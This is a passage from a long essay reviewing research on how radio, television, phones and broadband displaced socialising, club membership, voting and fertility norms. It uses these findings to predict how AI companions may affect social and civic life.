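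*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002) followed 208 of the project's participants for three years and found that the earlier harm had dissipated, except that stress still rose with use. One of the team's guesses about why, reported in Carnegie Mellon News (2001), was that people had more electronic messages to get through. The researchers also surveyed 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998 and 1999. In that group, internet use generally went with more communication, more social involvement and better well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of support did best, while introverts and people with little support did worse, a pattern the researchers called "rich get richer".

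The reversal has at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for a new medium. Users may have changed, as beginners learned what the internet was good for and stopped wasting evenings on it. The internet may have changed, because by 1998 many more of a user's friends and relatives were online, and this network externality made a medium for meeting strangers useful for reaching people the user already knew. Or the first result may have been partly an accident. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) described the original effects as small but reliable, but the sample was also small, and the study compared heavier users with lighter ones and had no group that stayed offline.

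The follow-up can't distinguish between the learning and network explanations for the reversal. If learning explains it, early harms from AI companions may fade as well. The network explanation gives no reason to expect that, because a companion doesn't become more useful to one person as others start using it. In either case, a study of people's first months with a medium measures its average effect on beginners, which can be the opposite of its effect later.

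A small experiment from the same period comes closer to AI companions than most internet research does. In *In Defense of the Internet* (2002), participants had five online chats with an anonymous partner, and their loneliness and depression fell while their self-esteem rose. I would not lean on it

 heavily, since scores on such questionnaires often improve with repetition alone, but it does suggest that typed conversation with a stranger can comfort people over a few sessions. It leaves open what they would have given up to keep the chats going.

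National surveys give mixed evidence on what the internet displaced. Technology Policy Institute's *Online Activities Crowding Out Socializing, Relaxing* (2011) reports that the economist Scott Wallsten, using the American Time Use Survey, found online leisure beginning to cut into socialising, relaxing and traditional television. Robinson and Lee's *Society's (Virtually) Time-Free Transition into the Digital Age* (2014) used the same survey, with more than 100,000 respondents, and another that went back to 1974. It concluded that digital technology had taken very little time from the rest of American life. Both findings can be right. People who spend an evening online do less of something else that evening, but national averages for socialising may hardly move if the internet mainly replaces time on other screens or saves time elsewhere.

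### What phones replaced

With mobile internet, people no longer had to be at a desk or on a sofa for media to displace other activities. In *3G Internet and Human Capital Development*, Jain and Stemper (2023) studied what happened to 15-year-olds as 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for comfortable browsing, spread between 2000 and 2018. They combined coverage maps with the results of 2.5 million students from 82 countries in PISA, an international school test. PISA records only whether a school is in a village, town, city or large city, not its exact location, so they compared how results changed across those four kinds of place within each country as coverage arrived.

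Students with coverage spent about 5 more hours a week online, 4 of them outside school. Their scores fell by 0.04 to 0.08 SD, which the researchers equate to about a quarter of a year's learning, and the weakest students' scores fell most. Students' sense of belonging at school and ease of making friends also fell, by 0.09 to 0.16 SD. Daily use of social media rose sharply, while online chatting and gaming did not change significantly.

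These are effects of access to coverage, and they can't easily be converted into effects of owning a phone. Coverage raised the share of students with a smartphone at home by about 10 percentage points. If all the extra time online had come from the students who had one because of coverage, each would have spent 50 more hours a week on the internet, so students who would have had smartphones anyway must have gone online more too.

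Lost study time doesn't explain the lower scores. Students reported about 20 minutes more homework a week, and missed classes account for less than 6 percent of the decline. Jain and Stemper suspect that distraction made the homework less productive. A time diary would record the extra homework time but not the distraction.

The results hold under two of the corrected methods for staggered arrivals, and scores weren't already diverging before 3G came. But the analysis divides each country into only four kinds of place, and the figures for hours online start only in 2012, after much of the expansion. Estimates that use lightning and older mobile networks as instruments for coverage are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The friendship result is based on how easily students say they make friends, which may differ from how much time they spend with friends.

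Röhlke's study of first phones found much less displacement. It followed 1,857 Australian children from age 10 or 11 to age 12 or 13, and compared the 1,319 who got their own phone in between with the 538 who still had none. Each child kept a one-day diary at both ages. Getting a phone had no statistically significant effect on reading, homework, organised sport or sleep. Time spent watching television, films and videos fell by 27.6 minutes a day, or 19 percent. The published version, *Does mobile phone use in early adolescence displace enrichment, physical activity* (Röhlke, 2025), also concludes that phones partly replaced older screens.

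That is what functional similarity predicts. But parents chose when to buy the phones, one day's diary is a noisy measure of a child's habits, and the survey didn't separate smartphones from simple phones. The study also didn't test whether phones displaced time with friends or conversation at home.

Age may explain part of the contrast with the 3G results, since parents still control much of an 11-year-old's day. Jain and Stemper found weak effects of coverage before age 13 and clearer ones from 13 to 15, just after the ages Röhlke's diaries cover.

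An experiment can avoid the bias that comes from who gets a phone and when. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 467 American and Canadian iPhone users agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls, texts and the internet on other devices still worked. Half started at once, and the other half, who started two weeks later, served as the control group. Daily screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes in the first group and from 336 to 322 in the group still waiting, a difference-in-differences of 139 minutes a day.

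People reported spending more of the freed time on offline activities, a combined category that included seeing people in person, exercise, hobbies and being outdoors. They consumed less news, television and video across all devices. Calls and messages did not change significantly. Participants also slept slightly more and felt more connected to others. Mood ratings collected by text message averaged 6.6 out of 10 in the first group and 6.0 in the group still waiting.

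The time-use results are weaker than the screen-time results. Participants rated whether they had done more or less of each activity than usual, which doesn't measure the change in minutes, and the analysis compared people with themselves before the block instead of with the control group. Participants also knew the purpose of the study, and 83 percent had wanted to cut down on their phones. Only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Even so, the trial suggests that when people who want to use their phones less do so, they spend some of that time seeing others.

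Taking a medium away from a few people is also different from undoing its arrival. When Castelo's participants went looking for company, everyone else still had a phone. If phones had already left fewer places where people met, two weeks without one could not bring those places back.

### What an AI companion should displace

Television mostly replaced radio, cinema and some evenings out, and people's first phones replaced time watching television. If functional similarity holds for AI companions, they should displace the activities they resemble most, which are conversation and asking people for help. The 3G study offers a hint of this, although mobile internet resembles conversation much less than AI companions do. Students with 3G coverage were less likely to have everyday talks with their parents or to get help with homework, but many countries didn't collect those answers.

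Under the fringe principle, companions should first displace unplanned talk, such as a call to a friend after a bad day or a teenager asking her father how to word an apology. Choir practice and a standing Friday dinner should lose little time, because other people expect those who usually come to be there. Companions should also take time from scrolling and video, especially among people who turn to companions out of boredom.

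Minutes may be a poor measure of the social contact people lose to chatbots. If a chatbot answers in three minutes a question that would have started a half-hour call to a sister, the user saves 27 minutes but doesn't talk to her. A study that recorded only time spent with the chatbot would find almost no effect. Researchers would need to count how often people call, confide in and ask favours of one another, which they can do in trials that give people AI or take it away.

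The prediction would fail if people mainly use companions when nobody else is available, such as at three in the morning or in a town where they know no one. Companions would then take time from sleep or other screens, and people would talk to each other as much as before.

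## Clubs, trust and voting

A new medium can change a community's social capital (the memberships, contacts and trust that let people act together) in at least three ways. It can take up evenings that people used to spend in groups. It can replace their source of news with one with more or less political news, which may affect whether they vote. And it can make organising easier, because someone who wants to start a residents' group no longer has to knock on every door.

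New media can reduce participation by taking up people's evenings, raise it by making it easier to organise, and do either by changing where people get their news. A natural experiment usually measures only the combined effect. To work out which of these effects mattered, researchers have to look at details such as which groups shrank and in which elections turnout fell.

### Fewer groups in Javanese villages

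Participation in community groups was high in rural Java, so it had a lot of room to fall. Olken's surveyors asked the head of each hamlet to list every group in it, and found an average of 179 groups per village, or one for every 15 adults. These included Koran study groups, neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer groups that maintained the village's shared infrastructure. The surveyors also asked one randomly chosen adult in each of more than 4,000 households about their own activities over the past three months.

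The table gives the access effect of one more television channel, which brought about 14 extra minutes a day of viewing and listening.

| Outcome | Average | Change per extra channel |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in the village | 179 | −6.8% |
| Meetings attended per adult in three months, from hamlet heads | 11 | −11% |
| Kinds of group a person took part in, from villagers | 4.3 | −0.19 |
| Times a person took part in three months, from villagers | 22.8 | −1.0 (not significant) |
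| Say most people can be trusted | 25% | −3.6 points |
| Trust people in their own village | 52% | −5.3 points |
| Trust people in their own neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 points (not significant) |

The hamlet heads' lists give stronger evidence than the villagers' own answers. The fall of 0.19 in the number of kinds of group, usually quoted from this study as a 4 percent decline, is significant only at the 10 percent level. The two sources also differ by a factor of two on how often people went to meetings, although both suggest a decline.

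Olken's national data, which cover the arrival of private channels between the early 1990s and 2003, support the direction of the result but leave its size uncertain. Each new channel lowered the share of people who had taken part in any organisation by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54 percent. When he used only the differences in reception caused by mountains, the estimated drop grew to 8 points. The number of types of organisation in a village also fell slightly, but this decline was no longer statistically significant in the mountain-only estimate.

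The effects of television and radio varied by type of group. Religious groups, which met often and accounted for 41 percent of attendance, showed no significant loss, and neither did health and women's groups. Groups tied to village government, such as work parties, neighbourhood associations and school committees, declined most. Savings groups, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns collecting it, became 14 percent less common with each extra channel. Members still paid the same amount at each meeting, so total savings through these groups fell.

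These losses don't fit well with the idea that a medium mainly displaces loosely organised activities. A savings group is tightly organised, since a member who stops coming still owes money to the others. Perhaps members finished their round and didn't join the next one. Whatever the reason, an activity with fixed dates and obligations can lose members over several years even if nobody skips a meeting in the first month.

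Villagers didn't replace the missing meetings with gatherings at home. Visits between friends and neighbours also seem to have fallen, though the drop isn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It was largest for visits to and from households without a television, which suggests that a medium can make life lonelier for people who don't use it.

However, only a small part of the extra media time came from group meetings. In a 2006 draft, Olken estimated that each additional hour of television and radio reduced time in group meetings by 0.14 to 0.16 hours. The published article gives the same fall in attendance but a larger increase in media time per channel, which would lower the estimate to about 0.1 hours, or six minutes. That is close to the rough upper limit for organised activities in Notel.

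### Less trust, but no worse roads

A shortage of free evenings can't directly explain why villagers trusted each other less. They may have had fewer chances to learn that other people keep their word, since groups are where neighbours lend money and share work. The programmes may also have given them a darker view of people. Trust fell least towards immediate neighbours, whom people meet whether or not they belong to a group. That fits both explanations, and the data can't separate them. If the programmes did darken villagers' view of people, that could itself have kept them away from meetings.

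Robert Putnam argued that communities with less social capital are governed worse. Olken could test this because every village in the study was building a road with public money and had to plan the work and account for the spending at open meetings. Surveyors attended four meetings in each village. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and wages, and estimated what each road had cost. On average, villages reported spending about 24 percent more than the engineers estimated.

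Each extra channel lowered attendance at these meetings by about 3 percent. But just as many people spoke, and the meetings were just as likely to include discussion of a corruption problem or lead to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or requesting an outside audit. Missing money didn't increase. In most versions of the analysis it fell by 3 or 4 percentage points, although the decline was not statistically significant when Olken changed which villages he included.

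The people who stopped coming to meetings were probably not the ones who had prevented corruption in the road projects. The fall in attendance was clearest among village officials, project staff and informal leaders, and an earlier experiment in the same villages found that drawing more people to the meetings didn't significantly reduce the amount of missing money either. Television could have affected the roads in some other way that offset a real loss of oversight, and neighbours can easily inspect a small road without a meeting. Still, the result is a reason not to treat attendance as a measure of how well a community runs. If AI companions reduced club membership, that would be worth knowing in itself, but it wouldn't show that anything the clubs did had got worse.

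Olken couldn't study voting, because 99 percent of the villagers said they had voted in the latest national election. The best evidence on voting comes from the United States.

### Radio and the votes of rural America

In 1930, 63 percent of households in New Jersey had a radio, compared with 5 percent in Mississippi. Three years later the federal government began a relief programme for the poor that distributed $3.6 billion by 1935, when all American governments together spent around $12 billion a year. State governors divided the money among counties. Strömberg (2004) found in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* that counties with many radio listeners received more relief money, after adjustment for poverty, unemployment and other differences.

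The explanation is that a governor who promises money to a county gains votes only from people who hear of the promise, care about it and turn out. In the early 1920s many farmers had no daily newspaper, so a promise to them won little support. Radio let politicians reach them directly and claim credit afterwards.

An earlier version, *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg 1999), estimates both effects separately. A county where the share of households with radios was one percentage point higher received 0.62 percent more relief money per person. Listeners' greater responsiveness to promises accounted for 0.55 percentage points of that increase, and higher turnout for 0.07. Radio also raised rural counties' funds by about 20 percent relative to otherwise identical urban counties.

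Radio had a large effect on turnout, although that effect contributed little to spending. Strömberg used changes within each county between 1920 and 1930 to estimate that about one in ten people who got a radio started to vote because of it. The share of households with a radio rose from almost zero in 1920 to about 80 percent in 1940. By his estimate, that would have added 8 votes per 100 inhabitants, two-thirds of the actual increase.

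That last calculation deserves less weight than the county comparisons. People chose whether to buy a radio, and comparing a county with itself removes only its permanent characteristics. If interest in politics was growing faster in some counties, their residents may have bought more radios and voted more for that reason. The Java study is less exposed to this problem because its differences in reception came from mountains. The county study's strongest evidence is its spending results. Richer counties owned more radios but needed less relief, so wealth would have tended to hide radio's effect on spending rather than create the appearance of one.

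### Television and the missing local news

Television reduced American voter turnout, according to *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006), although many observers had expected it to make citizens better informed. Television reached American homes faster than radio had. By 1960, 87 percent of households owned a set, and the average household watched for more than five hours a day.

Television stations opened first in large, rich cities, but two interruptions made the timing more accidental. The Second World War halted construction, and in 1948 regulators stopped issuing licences for more than three years because stations were interfering with each other. Signals also reached roughly 100 miles, so some farming counties got television early only because they were near a big city. Gentzkow could compare them with similar farming counties that got it later.

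In off-year elections, which choose members of Congress but not a president, turnout fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each year a county had television, or 2 points in a decade. In presidential years the estimated fall was a third as large and not statistically significant. By Gentzkow's preferred calculation, television accounts for about half of the decline in off-year turnout outside the South since the 1950s. That share is a rough estimate, because other reasonable versions of the calculation put the loss from television by 1970 at 4.1 to 9.5 points.

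His regression is of an older type that can mistake a growing effect in places that got television early for a background trend. He allowed the effect to grow by a fixed amount for each year of television, but this solves the problem only if the effect grew steadily and at the same rate everywhere. A simpler comparison is reassuring because turnout in the early counties fell relative to the late ones until 1952, and after adjustment for differences between the counties, the gap stopped widening once the late ones were getting television too.

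A loss of news can explain why the effect was concentrated in off-years. Evenings lost to television can't easily explain that alone, since voting takes about as long in either kind of election. Until 1963, two of the three networks gave the evening news only 15 minutes, and local stations usually scheduled half an hour, of which 20 minutes went to sport and weather. In the early 1950s, network radio carried about seven times as much scheduled news as network television. Newspapers covered local candidates, whom television mostly ignored.

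A national survey of 1,899 people around the 1952 election shows television taking the place of newspapers and radio. People in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio, but 45 points more likely to have watched something about it on television. Among those who planned to vote, people in television counties were 25 points less likely to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. They were no worse at naming candidates for governor or the Senate, whose statewide races were easier for a station to cover. The survey covers only one year, so it can't show what people in the television counties knew before television arrived. The 25-point gap is also suspiciously large, given that only 26 percent of the whole sample could name a House candidate.

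Gentzkow also tested whether television reduced off-year turnout more where a station's signal covered many congressional districts, since the station had less time for each race. It did, and the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. But in the 1952 survey, people in those areas didn't know significantly less about their candidates, so the evidence that television lowered turnout by leaving people less informed is incomplete.

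### Why the sign changed

Radio and television were both new broadcast media that brought entertainment and some news into the home. Their opposite effects on turnout make sense once the calculation includes what people stopped using:

change in political information = news from the new medium − news lost from older media

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer's wife starts listening to 10 minutes of radio news a day and still reads the weekly paper, so she gains 10 minutes of news a day. Ten years later the family buys a television. She now watches 5 minutes of television news a day but spends 15 fewer minutes on radio news and reading, so she loses 10 minutes overall, even though she learned something new from television.

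Newspaper circulation per person began to fall sharply when television arrived, but there was no similar decline when radio did. Gentzkow suggests that radio displaced less reading because people can read and listen at the same time. Radio also carried more politics and reached rural people who had little news to give up. Evidence on newspapers is consistent with this. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2008) found that an additional paper raised turnout in both congressional and presidential elections.

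Television does not necessarily reduce voting. Gentzkow cites a study that found some evidence of higher turnout where the cable channel Fox News became available. Fox News added a channel full of politics to homes that already had television, whereas the arrival of television itself brought situation comedies to homes that had relied on newspapers.

### Italian television without the news

Italy provides the cleanest example of entertainment television without news. Silvio Berlusconi built a private network, Mediaset, by buying local stations in the early 1980s, a decade before he entered politics. Its channels showed soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, and carried no news until 1991. The state broadcaster devoted much of its airtime to news and educational programmes.

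A good Mediaset signal reached about half of Italy's population in 1985 and 98 percent by 1990. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) used the terrain between transmitters and municipalities to compare places that got the network before 1985 with similar places that got it a few years later. They found that early access raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, when he first ran in 1994.

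In the 2017 version of their paper, Durante and colleagues estimate the difference at about 1 percentage point and find that it lasted for five elections, through 2008. In 2013 the difference disappeared, and the same municipalities gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party. Loyalty to Berlusconi can't explain that switch. The researchers think entertainment television had made voters more open to populist politicians in general.

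Among people who first got Mediaset before the age of 10, or at 55 or older, the effect on voting for Forza Italia was close to 10 points. Both groups were the heaviest viewers, but the effect seems to have had a different cause in each. Those who had watched as children scored lower on reading and arithmetic tests as adults, were less interested in politics and took part less in voluntary associations. The older viewers had grown attached to the channels, and when Mediaset introduced news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi, they were more likely to watch them.

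No data survive on who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so these estimates measure the effect of living within reach of a good signal. Because almost everyone had access by 1990, they reflect only a few extra years of it. They exclude any change that the network made to the whole country.

The children's results show why it is hard to judge a medium quickly. A survey in 1986 could have recorded how many hours an eight-year-old spent watching cartoons, but not whether she would join an association at 25.

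### Broadband in Germany and Britain

The Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Internet Displace Social Capital?* raises the possibility that if television could displace social capital, on-demand content might too. But the internet also carries messages and event listings, so it could send people out of the house as well as keep them in.

A mistake by the German telephone company made a good test possible. After reunification, the company had to install telephone lines in many East German districts. In 213 areas with 11 percent of the region's households, its engineers chose an advanced optical system called OPAL, which looked like the better technology. But when broadband arrived in the early 2000s, it ran over ordinary copper wire and didn't work on OPAL, so households in those areas went without it for years.

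Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone?*, used this accident as an instrument for having broadband at home in 2008. They measured how often people went to the theatre, bars and concerts, saw friends and relatives, volunteered and took part in local politics. Almost every estimated effect of broadband was positive, as was the effect on an index combining all these activities. Political interest rose significantly. In municipal election data, the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small fall in turnout caused by broadband.

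The evidence on clubs and volunteering is less firm than the evidence on turnout. The estimates based on OPAL have wide margins of error. Bauernschuster and colleagues also followed individuals from 2001 to 2008, which gave precise results and ruled out large losses. But that method compares people who chose to get broadband with people who didn't, and some might have ordered it because they had become more outgoing. There is good evidence that living in an OPAL area was an accident, since it didn't predict whether a household had slow internet in 2000 or how sociable its members were before broadband spread.

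Evidence from the rest of Europe is less reassuring. Bauernschuster and colleagues cite research by Falck, Gold and Heblich that found broadband lowered voter turnout in West Germany. Homes more than about four kilometres from their telephone exchange couldn't get a usable connection, so the researchers compared places on either side of that limit.

Geraci, Nardotto, Reggiani and Sabatini (2022) also used distance from the exchange, following British households into the 2010s. Faster internet reduced involvement in political parties, trade unions and voluntary organisations, but had no clear effect on how often people saw friends and family.

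The German and British results may differ because the German study stopped too early. Its measures of social life end in 2009, when few Germans had a smartphone and people used home broadband at a desk. The studies also counted different things. An index that includes trips to bars can rise while membership of a political party falls, although the East German estimates for volunteering and politics showed no sign of such a fall. Neither explanation accounts for the different turnout results in the two halves of Germany, which come from roughly the same years. The British result should count for more on clubs because it measures formal participation over a longer period. The German results together leave the effect on voting uncertain.

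In Java, people left groups and, if anything, visited each other less, whereas British broadband users left committees but kept their friends. Unlike television, the internet helps people arrange to meet friends, but this doesn't help committees find members.

### When organisers catch up

Campante, Durante and Sobbrio reported in 2018 that broadband at first reduced turnout in Italy's national elections, mainly because voters with more extreme views stayed home. During the same years, it encouraged other kinds of political participation, online and in person. The drop in turnout later reversed as new political movements learned to use the internet to reach people who had stopped voting. The most successful was the Five Star Movement, which organised local groups through a website for arranging meetings.

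This is the clearest case of new media making organising easier, but the effect took years to appear. Broadband alone didn't bring people back to the polls. Somebody had to notice that a large group of disaffected voters could now find each other, and build a party for them. Data ending in 2008 would have suggested that broadband kept Italians from voting, while data from 2013 alone might have suggested that it mobilised them.

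Durante and colleagues found that the Five Star Movement also gained votes where entertainment television had arrived early. By weakening civic habits in childhood, television may have prepared an audience that another medium later helped to organise. This link is speculative, because the two studies rely on different accidents of geography and neither tested the two media together.

### Losing trust in governments

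Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined data on the spread of 3G networks with surveys of more than 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Where coverage grew, people on average became less approving of their government. This finding complicates the view, common among researchers, that trust is a community asset and any decline in it is a harm.

The effect appeared only where the internet was uncensored, and it was stronger where the government censored the traditional press. Real corruption scandals also raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G. These findings are consistent with people learning things that officials had kept from them. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties didn't benefit.

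Lower confidence in a corrupt government is a correct judgement. The Javanese villagers' loss of trust in people from their own village is harder to defend in that way, because national broadcasts rarely reported on village affairs. Surveys of chatbot users will need to make the same distinction, because a single average may not show whether people have lost trust in a dishonest minister or in their neighbours, and the two call for different responses.

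### What chatbots might do to civic life

The most direct prediction from Java and Britain is that committees, savings groups and voluntary organisations will gradually lose members as people take up AI companions. This depends on whether people use companions during the hours when groups meet, since talking to a chatbot at midnight doesn't keep anyone from a committee meeting. If people join clubs partly for company, a companion could also make them less inclined to join, even if they use it for only a few minutes a day.

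Chatbots' effect on news should depend on what they replace. In experiments reported in 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute asked people to research political questions with either a chatbot or ordinary internet search. Both groups improved about equally at telling true claims from false ones. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots leave people misinformed whenever they ask about politics.

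An experiment that assigns people a political topic doesn't show what they would talk about if they chose for themselves. Early television could inform people too, and many Americans watched the 1952 campaign on it, but most of what they watched was entertainment. Someone who spends an hour talking to a companion about her day may learn nothing about the local election, and she may skip the radio bulletin she used to hear while cooking. The earlier calculation would then give a loss of information even if the chatbot were perfectly accurate.

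Persuasion is a separate matter, because a well-informed source can still push its audience in one direction. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that conversations with the models could shift political opinions. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to fill its answers with facts increased its persuasiveness the most, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

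Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points. The participants had agreed to a political conversation, and most would never have started one themselves.

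The participants had no history with the chatbot, whereas older Italian viewers had watched Mediaset for years before it offered news. Those viewers seem to have chosen its news because they were attached to its channels. People who have confided in a companion for a year might likewise be more receptive to what it says about an election, or they might find political talk from a friend-like chatbot jarring and change the subject. One-off conversations with an unfamiliar model can't show which is more likely.

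Chatbots could also make organising easier by drafting petitions, explaining how to register a charity or writing minutes. Italy's experience suggests that these gains would come late and depend on organisers. Radio let governors in the 1930s address thousands of listeners at once, whereas a politician can't reach chatbot users in their private conversations unless they ask about that politician.

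These three sets of chatbot experiments recorded what people knew, what they thought and how they said they would vote, but not whether they joined a group, went to a meeting or cast a ballot. Turnout would be the easiest of these to add in the United States, where official records show who voted in each election. Researchers who give people a chatbot, or pay them to stop using one, could ask participants for permission to check their voting records, starting with an off-year election.

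## Norms and family size: what audiences took from broadcasts

Brazilian women had an average of 6.3 children in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000. No government policy explains the fall, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time. Over the same decades television reached most Brazilian homes, and its most popular programmes showed women with one child or none.

Viewers may have picked up an idea of how people live from those programmes, whether or not they gave up club evenings or local news to watch them.

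### How a broadcast changes what seems normal

A norm is what people believe others do and approve of. A broadcast can shift a norm because viewers who repeatedly see the same way of life revise their idea of what is normal, and they know their neighbours saw it too. For example, a woman who wants two children in a village of large families may fear her mother-in-law's disapproval. If the whole village has spent a year following a heroine with one child, she can guess that small families no longer shock anyone there.

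A simple formula describes the first step:

new idea of normal = (1 − w) × old idea + w × what the medium shows

Here w is the weight a viewer gives the medium, between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one woman thinks eight children normal and another thinks four. Both watch a serial in which families have one child, and both give it a weight of 0.1. Afterward they think 7.3 and 3.7 children normal. Both norms fall, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.6, so a shared broadcast also brings its viewers' norms closer together.

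In a study published in 2019, the political scientist Eric Arias tried to separate the two steps using an audio soap opera against violence towards women in a town in Oaxaca, Mexico. Some people listened to it privately, while others heard it in public, where they knew their neighbours were hearing it too. Private listening changed little, but public listening made people less accepting of violence. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one small town, but few other studies test the second step directly.

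### Brazil's soap operas

The network Rede Globo has a near-monopoly on Brazilian soap operas, or novelas, and a typical one draws 60 to 80 million viewers. Globo began broadcasting in 1965 with the support of the military government. Its signal reached 4 of 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used those entry dates to estimate the effect of Globo's arrival on births. They compared changes in areas that had received the signal with changes in areas that hadn't, using the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991. For the years 1979 to 1991, they also used the ages of the children living with each woman to work out when she had given birth.

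The table gives the access effects from a 2008 draft by La Ferrara and colleagues.

| Women aged | Chance of giving birth in a year | Change with Globo coverage | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–49 | 9% | −0.6 points | −6% |
| 15–24 | 10% | −0.2 points (not significant) | – |
| 25–34 | 13.5% | −1 point | −8% |
| 35–44 | 5.7% | −0.7 points | −11% |

The broadcasts' effect on births was about as large as the fall associated with two more years of schooling for the woman. It was larger in poorer and less educated households, which had fewer other ways of learning how small families lived. The age pattern matches how Brazil's birth rate fell. Women in 1991 started families as early as women had in 1970 but stopped sooner. The average woman had one child by the age of 24 in both years, but by her early thirties she had 4.4 in 1970 and 3.2 in 1991.

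Globo reached rich areas first, and births might already have been falling faster there. Governments handed out television licences to reward allies, which helped make the timing less predictable. La Ferrara and colleagues found no decline in births in the ten years before Globo arrived in an area. Neither future coverage nor coverage in neighbouring areas predicted current births.

The study uses the older kind of regression, which can give misleading estimates when effects grow over time. That is less of a concern here because the effect appeared at once and then stayed about the same size. The speed is a little surprising, since pregnancy takes nine months and people presumably take longer than that to change their minds about family size.

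Globo's local arrival explains only a small part of the national decline. A 6 percent cut from the 1970 rate of 5.8 children per woman is about 0.35 children, while the rate fell by 2.9 between 1970 and 1991. The comparison leaves out any influence that novelas had on the whole country at once, such as through magazines or relatives in the city.

### Names, plots and a rival network

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the content of the novelas helped reduce births. Television could also reduce births even if viewers took nothing from the programs, for example by keeping couples up late.

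La Ferrara and colleagues coded 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. This was partly for practical reasons, since a plot built around four or five families gets confusing if each has six children. The novelas didn't discuss family planning. But in an earlier study, groups of women who were asked to assemble pictures of television families and ordinary ones made the television families small, rich and happy, and the ordinary ones large, poor and unhappy.

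Children's names show that viewers took something from the plots. In a random sample of 366 areas, the researchers checked whether the 20 most common names among children born in 1994 included a leading character from that year's novelas. The names included one in 33 percent of areas with Globo and 8.5 percent of areas without it. Only 47 areas still lacked the signal, and they were probably unusual, but adjusting for wealth, schooling and other measured differences left the gap almost unchanged.

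The rival network SBT, which started in 1980, showed imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no significant effect on births, even in places that Globo hadn't reached. This evidence is limited because SBT had a much smaller audience and a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect.

The best evidence comes from comparing women within the same area and year. Globo's effect on births was larger for women within four years of the age of a leading character in that year's novelas. The characters' ages went up and down from year to year, so a steady trend towards smaller families can't easily explain the pattern. Births also fell more after years in which a heroine moved up in social class.

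La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since every area that received Globo also received its novelas. Together the tests are good evidence that content mattered, but they can't show whether a woman had fewer children because she wanted fewer or because she expected less disapproval.

### Cable television in Indian villages

Unlike a census, the survey used in *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) asked women about their opinions as well as births. It covered 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages and was repeated each year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the survey, while 91 already had it and 68 never got it. The paper compared how women's answers changed across these villages. Within a year of cable's arrival, women were less accepting of wife-beating, less likely to want their next child to be a boy and less likely to be pregnant,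 and they had more say in household decisions.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and mostly reproduced its results. But when they separated women by education, cable had almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54 percent of the sample. The survey asked women in which of six situations it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. Cable reduced the number of situations educated women accepted by 0.32, compared with about 0.06 for women with no education.

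The paper's figures don't support the obvious explanation that uneducated women changed less because they watched less. Among women without education, 57 percent watched television every week in villages with cable, against 19 percent in villages without it. Among educated women, the shares were 84 and 61 percent. The difference in viewing was therefore larger in the group that changed less. Educated women may have found it easier to act on what they saw, or to identify with the characters. In Brazil, by contrast, the least educated responded most, so it would be unwise to assume that a new medium has the most influence on people with little schooling.

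Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions. Jensen and Oster said it asked about a wife whose family failed to provide expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the overall effect on acceptance of beating shrinks from 0.16 situations to 0.11 and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation didn't change.

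The economist Berk Özler thought much of this unfair. Writing about an earlier version of the re-analysis in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, he objected that the critics had dropped questions arbitrarily and run more than 50 subgroup tests without allowing for chance findings. He also quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only 1 of 18 ways of building the index made the result non-significant.

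Özler is right that anyone who tries enough variations will find one that fails. A stronger objection is that only 21 villages got cable during the study. Iversen and Palmer-Jones calculate that a study of this size would usually miss effects as small as the ones reported. When such a study does find an effect, the result is more likely to be a fluke or an overestimate. In their reconstruction of the school data, enrolment in some age groups also dipped in the year before cable came, which suggests that the villages were already changing. The finding on women's say in decisions survived most of the checks and deserves some confidence, more than the finding on violence does.

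Women in homes without a television also gained more say in some decisions after cable arrived. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or picked up new ideas from women who had seen the programmes, but the data don't record where anyone watched. In either case, dividing the effect of cable access by the share of households with a television would overstate the effect on owners.

### A reality show and teenage births

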